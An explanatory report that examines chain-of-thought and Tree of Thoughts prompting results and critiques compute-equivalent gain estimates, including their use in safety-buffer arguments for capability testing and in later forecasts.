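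Better wording improved accuracy much less than more samples or a better model did. On GSM8K, a vote over ten chains raised the detailed prompt's score from 58.7% to 73.7%, a gain of 15 points. The old instruction reached 70.7% with the same vote, so the new wording added only 3 points. Without voting, the old instruction scored 56.4% on text-davinci-003, compared with the 40.7% that Kojima and colleagues reported on its predecessor, text-davinci-002. The main experiments covered only one model, so they don't show how the benefit of a plan depends on model size.

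### Tree of Thoughts

In all the methods so far, a chain that starts badly usually ends badly. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, let a program explore several partial solutions and drop the unpromising ones. Their main test was the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers with basic arithmetic. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, one can make (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The search goes like this:

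1. The model sees the four numbers and proposes possible first operations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. With a different prompt, the model rates whether 24 is still within reach from each position, as sure, maybe or impossible. It does this three times per position.
3. The program keeps the five best positions, and the model proposes the next operations from each of them. After three rounds, the model writes out the full equation.

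On 100 fairly hard games of 24, GPT-4 solved 7.3% when it answered directly and 4.0% with a chain of thought. About 60% of the chains made 24 impossible to reach with their first operation. A vote over 100 chains solved 9.0%. Tree of Thoughts solved 45% when it kept only the best position in each round, and 74% when it kept the best five.

The jump from 4% to 74% overstates the benefit of the search, because the search also used far more compute. It used about 5,500 tokens per game, compared with 67 for one chain of thought and 18 for a direct answer. When the model sampled 100 chains per game, using about 6,700 tokens, at least one chain was right in 49% of the games. This sampling is a realistic alternative to the search because a program can easily check which equations make 24. At a similar number of tokens, the search raised the share of games solved from 49% to 74%.

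Results on other tasks were mixed. In small crosswords, the method got 60% of words right, compared with 15.6% for a chain of thought, and completely solved 4 of 20 puzzles. On 100 GSM8K problems, GPT-4 already scored 86% with a chain of thought, and a simple version of the method raised that to 90%.

Tree of Thoughts depended heavily on the strength of the model. GPT-3.5, which is weaker than GPT-4, solved only 19% of the Game of 24 problems with it. Yao and colleagues then split the work between the two models. The pair solved 64% when GPT-4 proposed the operations and GPT-3.5 rated them, but only 31% when they swapped roles. Most of GPT-4's advantage therefore came from proposing better operations.

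Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, reached the same conclusion with open models of known size. To vary one part at a time, they replaced either the proposals or the ratings with simulated ones of a fixed accuracy. In the Game of 24, models with 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters were almost equally good at rating positions, but the larger ones proposed much better operations. Tree of thoughts solved 33.7% of the games when a strong model made the proposals, compared with 3.5% for the simpler methods, but it brought no gain when a weak model made them. In a logic puzzle about people who always lie or always tell the truth, it often did worse than a single chain of thought, perhaps because there are far fewer possibilities to search. The 8-billion-parameter model's proposals in this puzzle were barely better than chance.

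### Inference costs and gains

Davidson and colleagues estimate that Tree of Thoughts uses about 100 times as much inference compute as a single chain of thought. Their tenfold figure for chain-of-thought prompting is relative to a direct answer. They estimate that the search visited about 70 positions per game and ran the model four times for each. The token counts from the Game of 24 roughly agree, at about 80 times those of one chain of thought, or about 300 times those of a direct answer.

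They also found too little data to estimate a compute-equivalent gain for Tree of Thoughts. On the Game of 24, GPT-3.5 solved 6% of the games when prompted directly and GPT-4 solved 7.3%, and there is no sensible way to extrapolate from those two scores to the 74% that GPT-4 reached with Tree of Thoughts.

| Method | Inference cost | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought with worked examples | Up to 10 times a direct answer | GSM8K: 17.9% → 56.9% (PaLM, 540 billion) |
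| "Let's think step by step" | One chain and a short second run | MultiArith: 17.7% → 78.7% (GPT-3) |
| Self-consistency | About 40 times one chain; 5 to 10 times for most of the gain | GSM8K: 56.5% → 74.4%, compared with one chain (PaLM, 540 billion) |
| Self-ask | Probably similar to one chain | Better than ordinary chain of thought on questions that combine facts |
| Plan-and-solve, detailed version | One chain that includes a plan | Six arithmetic sets: 70.4% → 76.7%, compared with "Let's think step by step" (GPT-3) |
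| Tree of Thoughts | About 100 times one chain | Game of 24: 4% → 74%, compared with one chain (GPT-4) |

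## 2023: The first compute-equivalent estimates

People who quantify the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting usually say it is worth nine or ten times more training compute. That figure comes from a survey that Davidson and colleagues published in December 2023. The survey analysed chain of thought as one of fourteen "post-training enhancements", a term that covers anything that improves a model after its initial training, from a better prompt to a web browser. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, had already discussed chains of thought that July, as one of several ways to improve a trained model's performance by using more compute for inference. The survey's new contribution was to express the benefits of very different techniques in one unit, the compute-equivalent gain.

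Davidson and colleagues calculated their estimates from scores that other researchers had published, using one paper per technique, and ran no experiments of their own. They don't have high confidence in any single estimate but put more trust in the overall picture.

### Reading a gain off published scores

Nobody had trained plain models to find the point at which they would match the improved ones, so Davidson and colleagues looked for existing models that came close. An appendix sets out their procedure:

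1. Take a paper that tests a technique, and find the benchmarks with scores both with and without it.
2. On each benchmark, look for a smaller model with the technique that beats a larger model without it. The two should have the same architecture and training method if possible.
3. Divide the larger model's training compute by the smaller model's.
4. If several pairs qualify, keep the highest ratio.

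The result is a lower bound when the smaller model outscores the larger one. Suppose a small model scores 50% with written steps, and a model trained with eight times the compute scores 45% without them. The larger model would need more compute to reach 50%, so the gain is above 8, but these two scores don't show how far above. When the smaller model scores just below the larger one, the compute ratio is a rough estimate instead.

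If no such pair exists, and there are plain models of at least three sizes, one can fit a log-linear curve to their scores. The curve assumes that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. In one of the survey's examples, about 200 times more training compute had raised a mathematics score from 52% to 72%, and a better way of training the model that checks solutions had raised it by 8 points. Eight points is 8/20 of the larger improvement, so the estimated gain is 200 to the power 8/20, or about 8. (That fit uses two points, fewer than the procedure asks for.)

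The curve can also give estimates that are far off. For Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on scientific text, it implies a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark when the model also generates many solutions and gives the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues call some of the curve's estimates implausibly high.

Keeping only the highest ratio favours the technique, because the published figure for each benchmark then describes the most favourable model size among those tested. This is reasonable for measuring what a technique can do for capable models. On GSM8K, written steps slightly lowered the score of the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, so its gain was below 1, but the published figure is for the 62-billion-parameter model.

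### The PaLM comparisons

For chain of thought, the survey relies on the PaLM scores from Wei and colleagues. Google trained all three PaLM models on the same 780 billion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size, at about 3.7 × 10²², 2.9 × 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The estimate of about nine for PaLM depends partly on which model sizes Google trained. With three models, any lower bound has to be one of three compute ratios: 7.8 (middle to smallest), 8.7 (largest to middle) or 67.5 (largest to smallest). If the true gain for the middle model were 40, the method would give a lower bound of about 9. If the true gain were 5, no pair of models would qualify.

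The published estimates are based on these pairs of models. The lead is how many points higher the smaller model scored with chain-of-thought prompting than the larger model did answering directly.

| Task | Models compared (parameters) | Smaller model's lead | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62 billion, 540 billion | 12.0 | 8.7 |
| MAWPS | 62 billion, 540 billion | 1.1 | 8.7 |
| Sports judgements | 8 billion, 62 billion | 3.1 | 7.8 |
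| Sports judgements | 62 billion, 540 billion | 13.1 | 8.7 |
| Last letters of two words | 8 billion, 540 billion | About 10 | 67.5 |
| Last letters of three words | 62 billion, 540 billion | More than 50 | 8.7 |

Davidson and colleagues round 8.7 up to a gain of about 9 for both GSM8K and MAWPS. That is a fair estimate for MAWPS, where the two models nearly tied, but it is much too low for GSM8K, at least for these models. On GSM8K, going from the middle model to the largest raised the direct-answering score by 8.3 points, while written steps raised the middle model's score by 20.3. If direct answering kept improving with compute at the same rate, a model without written steps would need about 200 times the middle model's compute to catch up.

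The figure of 200 is unreliable because it comes from extending a line through two points far beyond the largest model anyone had tested. But it shows how uncertain the figure of nine is. There is also an error in the other direction, because the largest PaLM was trained on too little text for its size. With better training, it would have scored higher without written steps, and the steps would have looked less valuable.

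The estimate for the sports task is also 9. Here the smallest model benefits as well, by enough to overtake the middle one. The benefit at a second model size makes this result somewhat more convincing than the one for GSM8K.

The largest gain, over 67, is for joining the last letters of two words. Even the smallest PaLM with written steps beat the largest without them. However, direct answering improved by only five points from the smallest model to the largest, so a model answering directly would need an enormous amount of compute to match almost any improvement. The gain of 67 therefore reflects how little scale helped direct answering as much as how useful the steps were. With names longer than those in the prompt, the smallest model got almost nothing right, which leaves only the comparison between the middle and largest models, where the gain is over 9.

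On the other arithmetic and commonsense benchmarks, Davidson and colleagues report only that the improvement was smaller. The 2022 scores give a rough idea of how much smaller. On questions about dates, written steps raised the middle model's score by 14.9 points, compared with the 19.2 points that separated it from the largest model. This implies a compute-equivalent gain of about 5 if scores rise evenly between the two sizes. The same calculation gives about 1.7 on the ASDiv word problems and 1.6 on commonsense multiple-choice questions. On SVAMP and the algebra questions, written steps lowered the middle model's score, so its gain was below 1.

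The survey's summary table summarizes these estimates as "> 9 on many benchmarks". That is more generous than the text, which gives "about 9" for the two mathematics sets and 9 or more for four of the twelve tasks in the original experiments. The ">" is correct for a lower bound, but the bound is 8.7, and "many" is harder to defend.

The 540-billion-parameter model gained the most points on GSM8K, but it has no estimate because that would require comparing it with a larger plain PaLM, which Google hadn't built. The estimate of nine is therefore for the 62-billion-parameter model. Like the other 2022 results, it measures the gain from written reasoning.

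### Other techniques on the same scale

Most techniques in the survey had a gain above 5 and many were above 20, so 9 is not unusually high. Davidson and colleagues also estimated how much extra compute each technique requires. They expressed any further training as a share of the model's original training compute, and the compute needed to produce an answer as a multiple of what it was before.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost | Inference cost |
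|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on some benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Few-shot prompting | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Verification | Over 26 on GSM8K | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | No increase |
| WebGPT | About 13 on open questions | 0.01% | No increase |
| LATS agent | Over 10 on programming problems | None | 80 times |

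SuperGLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks. In verification, the model writes 100 solutions, and a copy of the model trained to recognise correct solutions picks the best one. Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, and WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 trained to use a web browser. LATS is a program that makes a model search through many possible solutions, test them and reflect on its failures.

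Verification can be compared directly with chain of thought because both have a figure for GSM8K. A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a verifier beat the 175-billion-parameter version without one. But verification required 7,500 training problems, further training for the verifier, and about 200 times the usual inference compute. Chain-of-thought prompting used eight solved problems and increased inference compute much less.

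Chain of thought stands out because it combines three advantages: it needs no training, uses a moderate amount of compute at inference, and helps with more than one kind of task. Few-shot prompting and LATS also need no training. Toolformer uses less compute at inference, but its gains depend on having a suitable tool, and it gained practically nothing on translation even though one of its tools was a translation system.

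The one-off compute estimates also leave out human labour. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the improved solution checker from the earlier example required only 0.001% of training compute, but it learned from human judgements of 800,000 individual steps. Even at five seconds each, these would take more than a thousand hours.

The techniques mostly shouldn't be ranked by gain, because they start from different baselines. Few-shot prompting's gain of 26 is relative to a prompt with no examples. Chain of thought's gain of 9 is relative to a prompt that already has examples, so it comes on top of any benefit from few-shot prompting. Verification's gain is relative to a model already trained on grade-school word problems. Multiplying the gains also doesn't give the combined effect of several techniques. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns, and point out that few papers report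 results for techniques both separately and in combination.

A model with nine times as many parameters needs about nine times as much compute for every token it writes. If the 62-billion-parameter PaLM writes ten times as many tokens as a direct answer takes, its answer uses about as much compute as a direct answer from the 540-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, writing out steps therefore gave the smaller model a better score than the larger model's direct answers, with similar inference compute and about a ninth of the training compute, a saving of about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training.

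This comparison is useful to a company deciding which model to build. Someone who already has a model and wants a better answer from it only needs to consider the extra inference compute, which for one user is tiny compared with the compute used in training. Davidson and colleagues thought this had consequences for safety testing.

### A safety buffer

In 2023, researchers were proposing that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities before release. For example, a developer might check whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and restrict access if it could. Such a test measures what the model can do with the techniques available at the time.

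Davidson and colleagues argue that this is only a lower bound on what the model may do later. They cite an estimate that GPT-4's training compute cost around $50 million, so few organisations could advance the state of the art by training a new model. Far more people could improve an existing one, since many of the techniques in the survey need less than 1% of the original training compute and a prompt needs none. Some improvements could be general and help with harmful tasks too. Others could be narrow but dangerous, and the survey mentions a team that connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and had it synthesise chemicals.

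Chain-of-thought prompting illustrates the problem. A tester who knew only direct answering would have measured about a third of the score that the 62-billion-parameter PaLM could reach on GSM8K with it. A regulator watching for large training runs would have missed the improvement, because it came from a change to the prompt.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers test models with the best available techniques and then leave a safety buffer, so that protective measures, such as limits on who can use the model, start before the model reaches a level of capability considered dangerous. A developer could do this by lowering the success rate at which a model counts as able to do a task, or the number of tasks it has to pass. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treated a capability threshold as met when the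 model passed half of the tasks.

The buffer could be smaller if the developer monitors how people use the model and can step in. A company that runs its model on its own servers can analyse what customers send and receive, limit how often they use it, or switch off a feature. Davidson and colleagues also want governance to cover what happens after training, since rules that apply only to large training runs would miss improvements that need little compute.

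I find the argument for testing with known techniques hard to dispute.

The size of the buffer is harder to determine, because it has to cover techniques that nobody has invented yet. A compute-equivalent gain of nine on word problems doesn't establish how large the buffer should be for, say, chemistry or hacking.

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for the organisation SaferAI, Eli and Joel extended the survey to try to estimate how fast such gains grow over time. This growth matters most for models whose weights are public or stolen, because the developer can no longer control what people add to them. They arrived at only very rough estimates and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They wanted experiments that test how well techniques combine and that measure dangerous capabilities directly rather than through the compute-equivalent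 gain.

### How the figure spread

Davidson and colleagues simplified the numbers almost immediately, in a summary for Epoch AI's website. They put the typical gain across all the techniques at 5 to 30 times "for relevant benchmarks", while the subtitle gives 5 to 20 times. Most entries in the original table are lower bounds, so a range wrongly suggests that their upper limits are known.

Governments then took an interest. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, came out in May 2024. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the report describes many post-training algorithms as worth more than 5 times the training compute on a given benchmark, and in some cases more than 20 times. The summary attributes these gains to fine-tuning, which is further training, but chain-of-thought prompting doesn't involve any.

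The following month, Aschenbrenner (2024) gave a separate figure for chain of thought, writing in *Situational Awareness* that it "can provide the equivalent of a >10x effective compute increase on math/reasoning problems". Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so an algorithm that halves the compute needed for the same result doubles effective compute. Kannegieter (2024), a critic of the essay, dates its release to 4 June and says its main claim is that artificial general intelligence could arrive as soon as 2027.

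For the tenfold figure, the essay cites the 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, which reports accuracy and doesn't convert it into compute. Doing the conversion with the PaLM models gives a gain of at least 8.7 times on GSM8K. A true gain above ten is quite possible there and nearly certain on the letter task. The claim is defensible for some tasks, but the paper doesn't establish it for mathematics and reasoning in general.

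Aschenbrenner kept two of the qualifications, by writing "can" and by limiting the claim to mathematics and reasoning. Several others disappeared:

- The estimate came from a 62-billion-parameter model, and written steps had lowered the GSM8K scores of much smaller ones.
- On most of the tasks the gain was below nine, including some sets of arithmetic problems.
- The comparison was with a model that answered directly.
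- Each answer took up to ten times as much inference compute.
- An appendix to the survey contains a second set of estimates, from newer models, that are far lower.

Aschenbrenner's forecast depends little on this figure. The chapter of Situational Awareness where it appears, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, adds up growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms. It treats chain of thought separately, as a form of "unhobbling", which means removing an obvious obstacle that keeps a model from using its abilities. Aschenbrenner admits that such gains are hard to put on the same scale as the others, but thinks they are at least roughly as large. For the wider group of techniques, he cites the range of 5 to 30 times and links to the summary on Epoch AI's website.

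*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a later paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a similar figure for reasoning models: a tenfold compute-equivalent gain on three science and mathematics benchmarks. That gain comes from reasoning training, so its closeness to the earlier estimate for prompting is a coincidence and doesn't confirm that estimate.

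## 2023: A second, much lower estimate and the limits of the measure

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting twice. The figure of nine is in the main text of their survey. In an appendix, they repeated the estimate with other models and tasks, and seven of the eight results were between 1.2 and 2.

They wanted a second estimate because they had doubts about the PaLM models. Google had trained the largest one on too little text for its size. The new data came from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which plotted the accuracy of a series of Anthropic models with and without written reasoning steps.

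### The models and the questions

Lanham and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model arrives at its answer. They weren't interested in compute, but they had scores with and without the reasoning because one of their checks was how often removing it changed the answer.

The models were chat assistants that Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) lists eight sizes in the series, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters.

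The model got a multiple-choice question, wrote its reasoning after the words "Let's think step by step", and then had to name the single most likely answer. For direct answering, it named the answer without any reasoning. The estimate therefore measures the gain from written reasoning, as the first one did, but without worked examples in the prompt. The reasoning averaged about four sentences.

The table gives the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter model, followed by the compute-equivalent gain that Davidson and colleagues calculated for the 52-billion-parameter model.

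| Task | Direct answering, 175 billion (%) | With written steps, 175 billion (%) | Compute-equivalent gain, 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 68 | 71 | 1.2 |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a Chinese civil-service exam) | 42 | 43 | 1.3 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 1.4 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 1.4 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88 | 90 | 1.5 |
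| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82 | 84 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71 | 66 | 2 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.05 |

On OpenBookQA and both ARC sets, the written reasoning had little chance to help because it changed the largest model's final answer less than 10% of the time. On LogiQA, it changed the answer fairly often but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from written reasoning on any of the eight tasks.

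### A line through two points

Davidson and colleagues calculated the gains by drawing a log-linear trend line through the direct-answering scores at 52 and 175 billion parameters. They found the model size at which the line reached the 52-billion-parameter model's score with written steps, then divided that size by 52 billion.

If direct answering improves by 10 points between the two sizes, and written steps add 2.8 points to the smaller model, the steps provide 28% of the improvement from scaling. The larger model is 3.37 times the size of the smaller one, so the gain is 3.37 to the power 0.28, or about 1.4. Working backwards from the published figures, excluding AQuA and HellaSwag, shows that written steps gave the smaller model between 15% and 44% of the improvement it would have got from growing to 175 billion parameters.

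When gains are this small, writing out steps uses a lot of compute for the improvement in score. A model with 40% more parameters, trained on the same text, would match a gain of 1.4 while answering directly. It would use about 40% more compute per token, but would write only one letter instead of four sentences.

The method fails on AQuA because the 175-billion-parameter model did worse at direct answering than the 52-billion one, so the line slopes downwards and gives higher scores to smaller models. Taken literally, the estimate of 0.05 means that a 2.6-billion-parameter model answering directly could match the 52-billion model's score with written steps. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate meaningless, but note that written steps added more than 10 points at 175 billion parameters, which suggests a large gain there.

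The figure for HellaSwag is also odd because it is the highest in the table, even though the 175-billion-parameter model scored almost five points lower on that task with written steps. The steps may have helped the smaller model and hurt the larger one. But the formula also gives a number above 1 if scores fell with both model size and written steps, so a gain of 2 doesn't establish that the steps helped.

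Two points are too few to show whether a straight line fits. The survey's own procedure requires at least three model sizes, and Anthropic's series had eight.

The calculation also assumes that Anthropic trained both models on the same amount of text, so the ratio of their training compute equals the ratio of their sizes. Lanham and colleagues don't give the amounts, and Davidson and colleagues inferred that they were equal from a 2021 Anthropic paper. If Anthropic had instead increased the text in proportion to the parameters, the compute ratio would be 3.37 squared, or about 11, and every gain in the table would be squared too. The range of 1.2 to 2 would become 1.4 to 4, still well below nine.

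### Why the second estimate is lower

Davidson and colleagues say the estimate dropped because the new tasks are less mathematical and symbolic, and because the new models were probably trained on enough text for their size.

The first reason explains a lot. AQuA is the only mathematics test in the second set and has no usable estimate, so the seven remaining figures are all for other kinds of questions. The PaLM models also had modest gains on many such questions. The same interpolation that gave 1.6 for everyday multiple-choice questions at 62 billion parameters gives about 1.8 for the household robot plans and 2.9 for the yes-or-no questions. Sports and dates were exceptions, with larger gains.

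The second reason concerns what the largest PaLM would have scored with better training. Google trained each model on 780 billion tokens, or about 98 per parameter for the smallest, 13 for the middle one and 1.4 for the largest, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla. At a ratio close to Chinchilla's, the largest PaLM's compute could have trained a model with roughly 150 billion parameters on nearly 3 trillion tokens.

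Such a model would presumably have answered better without written steps, which would have narrowed the smaller models' lead. How much this matters depends on the benchmark:

- On MAWPS, the middle PaLM with written steps led the largest without them by only 1.1 points. A slightly better large model would have brought the gain below nine.
- On GSM8K the lead was 12 points. Better training would have had to raise the largest model's score from 17.9% to 29.9% to have the same effect.
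- On the two-word letter task, the comparison starts from the smallest model, which had far more text per parameter than Chinchilla. Google could have reached the same score with less compute, and this pushes the estimated gain down. So there the two errors partly cancel out.

It isn't clear that the Anthropic models were much better in this respect. Davidson and colleagues expected them to be, because Lanham and colleagues' paper came out long after DeepMind's findings about training on more text. But the models are older than that paper, since Ganguli and colleagues had already used the series in February 2023. The two assumptions also conflict, because models of different sizes can't all have had the right amount of text for their size if they all had the same amount.

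Davidson and colleagues also chose model sizes differently for the two estimates, which the appendix doesn't discuss. For PaLM, they kept the highest ratio from any pair of models, while for the Anthropic series they looked only at 52 billion parameters. On HellaSwag and both ARC sets, written steps added the most points at 13 billion, so 52 billion wasn't the most favourable size.

A task on which both families have a usable estimate would help test the two explanations. The two sets share only AQuA, where PaLM's direct answers also got slightly worse between the two largest sizes, so AQuA doesn't provide that comparison. I think the tasks explain most of the drop. If so, the appendix is decent evidence that written steps were worth little on ordinary exam and science questions, but it is hardly evidence of how much they were worth on word problems.

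### The gain depends on the model's size

Even with perfect data, the compute-equivalent gain of chain-of-thought prompting wouldn't be a single number. An invented example shows why:

| Training compute | Direct answering (%) | With written steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 25 |
| 100 | 30 | 50 |

Direct answering improves by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. At compute 1, written steps don't change the score, so the gain is 1. At compute 10, they raise the score from 20% to 25%, which direct answering would reach at a compute of about 32, so the gain is about 3.2. At compute 100, they raise it from 30% to 50%. If the trend continued, direct answering would need a compute of 10,000 to reach that score, so the gain is 100.

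The other definition of the gain is the factor by which the technique reduces the compute needed to reach a given score. A model that answers directly needs compute of 100 to score 30%. With written steps, it needs about 16, since 30% is a fifth of the way from 25% to 50%. The gain is therefore 100 divided by 16, or about 6.3.

So at compute 100, the gain is either 100 or 6.3, depending on the definition. Both are horizontal distances between the same two curves, the first at a score of 50%, which the large model reaches with written steps, and the second at 30%, which it reaches without them.

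Davidson and colleagues call the second definition equally valid, and they avoid applying their estimates to larger models. They also warn that they measured each technique at a different scale, which could bias comparisons between techniques if all the gains grow with model size.

Later work on training methods has mostly used the second definition. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calculates the gain by comparing the compute of a baseline model with that of a more efficient model that performs equally well. It also classifies improvements by whether they help about as much at low compute as at high compute, and chain-of-thought prompting would count as "compute-dependent". *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* adds that a technique's multiplier can seem to grow over time just because developers train larger models. Someone who measured the gain from chain-of-thought prompting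 on each year's largest model could therefore mistake the effect of larger models for progress in prompting.

### GSM8K at three model sizes

The same problem appears in the real data. The gains in the next table were calculated for this report and are not published estimates. They use GSM8K scores from Wei and colleagues and training compute from Wei and colleagues' survey of emergent abilities. The calculation assumes that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute between neighbouring models. Beyond the largest model, it extends the line through the two largest models.

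| PaLM model | Direct answering (%) | With written steps (%) | Gain as extra compute needed | Gain as compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | 200 | 5 |
| 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | 26,000 | 23 |

The "extra compute" column follows the survey's definition. For the middle model, only the lower bound of 8.7 is firm.

The figure of 26,000 is too unreliable to use. It implies that a plain model would need about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP to score 56.9%, more than 3,000 times the common estimate for GPT-4 that Davidson and colleagues cite. Nobody had tested a plain PaLM model near that scale, so the result depends almost entirely on the slope of the extrapolated line. If direct answering improved twice as fast beyond 540 billion parameters as it did just below, the gain would be about 160. Such a change is quite possible, because the slope had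 already risen by two thirds from the first pair of models to the second. A single line fitted to all three models gives a gain of about 360,000.

The "compute saved" column is more stable because it doesn't rely on estimates for models larger than the ones Google trained. The largest PaLM scored 17.9% without written steps. With them, the smallest model scored less than that and the middle one scored more, so a model between those two sizes would have matched it. If scores with written steps rise steadily with size, the saving is between 8.7 and 68 times, whatever the shape of the curve. The estimate of 23 comes from drawing a straight line between the two models. If most of the improvement came just below 62 billion parameters, the true saving would be closer to 8.7.

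For the middle model's plain score of 9.6%, the same reasoning gives a saving of between 1 and 7.8 times. Nine times is thus a reasonable minimum for the training compute that could have been saved in matching the largest PaLM's direct answers on GSM8K. Written steps raised that model's own ability far above that of any plain PaLM, and the estimate doesn't measure this gain.

### When more training compute doesn't help

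A high gain can mean that a technique works well, or that training larger models works badly. In the straight-line calculation, the gain is 10 to the power of the points that the technique adds, divided by the points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. For a technique that adds 10 points:

| Points from ten times more compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 20 | About 3 |
| 10 | 10 |
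| 5 | 100 |
| 2 | 100,000 |
| 0 | No finite value |

The technique is equally useful in every row. Only the baseline changes, and the calculated gain grows without limit as the baseline gets flatter. If the baseline slopes downwards, the formula gives a number below 1 even when the technique helps, as happened on AQuA.

In Wei and colleagues' arithmetic tests of PaLM, written steps raised the largest model's score by 9.6 points on SVAMP and 10.6 on AQuA. On SVAMP, the score for direct answers had risen by 21.2 points from the middle model to the largest, so if that trend continued, 9.6 points would be worth about 2.7 times the training compute. On AQuA, the score for direct answers had fallen by 0.4 points between the same two models, so the 10.6-point gain has no compute equivalent.

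On the letter task, the largest PaLM scored only 0.8 points higher than the middle one when answering directly, while written steps raised the middle model's score by about 78 points. Extending the line gives an even stranger result, a gain of roughly 10^92. The survey's lower bound of 67 is more sensible. But if Google had trained a fourth model with a thousand times the compute, and it had still failed at the task, the published gain would be far higher, even though written steps would have the same effect.

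This matters especially for chain of thought, because Wei and colleagues expected the method to help most where the scaling curve is fairly flat. Its compute-equivalent gain is therefore often least reliable on the tasks where it is most useful. Davidson and colleagues consider the measure meaningless for tasks that no plain model can do, such as those that require running code.

### Which benchmarks get measured

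The choice of benchmarks probably also raises published gains. Davidson and colleagues note that researchers may be tempted to test a new technique on datasets that make it look good. Only papers that include larger plain models in the comparison contain enough data to calculate a gain, and researchers are more likely to include those models when the comparison favors their method. The highest figures may therefore come from benchmarks on which scaling does little, and they may not carry over to other tasks. Davidson and colleagues also selected results themselves, reporting gains only for the tasks they thought most representative.

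The second estimate has some of this bias too, because Lanham and colleagues picked eight tasks they expected to benefit from explicit reasoning. But they were testing whether the reasoning was faithful and had no new prompting method to promote, so they had less reason to look for large gains. The gains were small even on these tasks, which makes it harder to treat nine as typical.

Davidson and colleagues recommend replacing such estimates with controlled experiments. Researchers would train one family of models, each on the right amount of text for its compute, and test them with and without chain-of-thought prompting on benchmarks chosen in advance. With enough model sizes, they could fit one curve for direct answers and another for answers with written steps, then calculate the gain at any point the curves cover.

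## 2022 to 2024: Why size mattered and how smaller models came to benefit

In 2022, writing out steps did not help small models on hard word problems, but it tripled the scores of the largest models. The main explanation for why it didn't help small models is that they got too many individual steps wrong, so their chains of thought rarely reached the right answer. The explanation for why large models did poorly when they answered directly is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the next token, so even a very large model needs written steps for a long problem.

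Neither explanation puts the threshold at a fixed number of parameters. By 2024, some models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gained more on GSM8K from writing out their steps than the 540-billion-parameter PaLM had.

### Errors compound

If errors are independent, as in the earlier five-step example, a model that gets each step right with probability p gets all six steps right with probability p⁶. The table compares p⁶ with invented scores for direct answering, which rise slowly as the model improves.

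| Accuracy per step (%) | All six steps right (%) | Direct answering (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| 80 | 26 | 15 | +11 |
| 95 | 74 | 20 | +54 |

The weakest and strongest of the three models are only 35 points apart in their skill at a single step, but writing out the steps lowers the weakest model's score and more than triples the strongest model's. The three PaLM models' scores on GSM8K follow a similar pattern.

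The break-even accuracy per step rises with the number of steps. A model that scores 10% when answering directly needs about 32% accuracy per step before a two-step chain helps, 68% for six steps and 83% for twelve. This fits the 2022 results, in which even the smallest PaLM gained from written steps on two short tasks, sports judgements and two-word names.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) gives a real example of compounding errors. The models had to track four letters in four boxes while the prompt swapped the contents of two boxes at a time. After 24 swaps, with every state written down, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 had the right arrangement in 30% of problems, and a model of the same nominal size from Alibaba's Qwen3 family had it in 85%. If all swaps are equally hard and the errors are independent, those scores correspond to about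 95.1% and 99.3% accuracy per swap, so a difference of about four points per swap nearly triples the final score.

Real errors aren't independent, and this can change the result in either direction. Some problems are harder than others. If a model is perfect on half of the problems and 60% accurate per step on the other half, its average accuracy per step is 80%, but it solves 52% of six-step problems instead of the 26% that independent errors would predict. Steps can also get harder as the chain gets longer. In the 2022 letter task, the middle PaLM scored 85% on two-word names, so independent errors would predict about 78% for three words and 72% for four. It scored 59.6% and 13.4%. The solved examples in its prompt had only two words, so longer names required it to extend the procedure beyond the length of those examples.

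The calculation also assumes that the model never fixes a mistake. If it corrected half of its errors before going on, the scores in the table would become 26%, 53% and 86%. The weakest model would then gain 16 points from written steps instead of losing five, so even a modest ability to self-correct could remove the threshold in this example.

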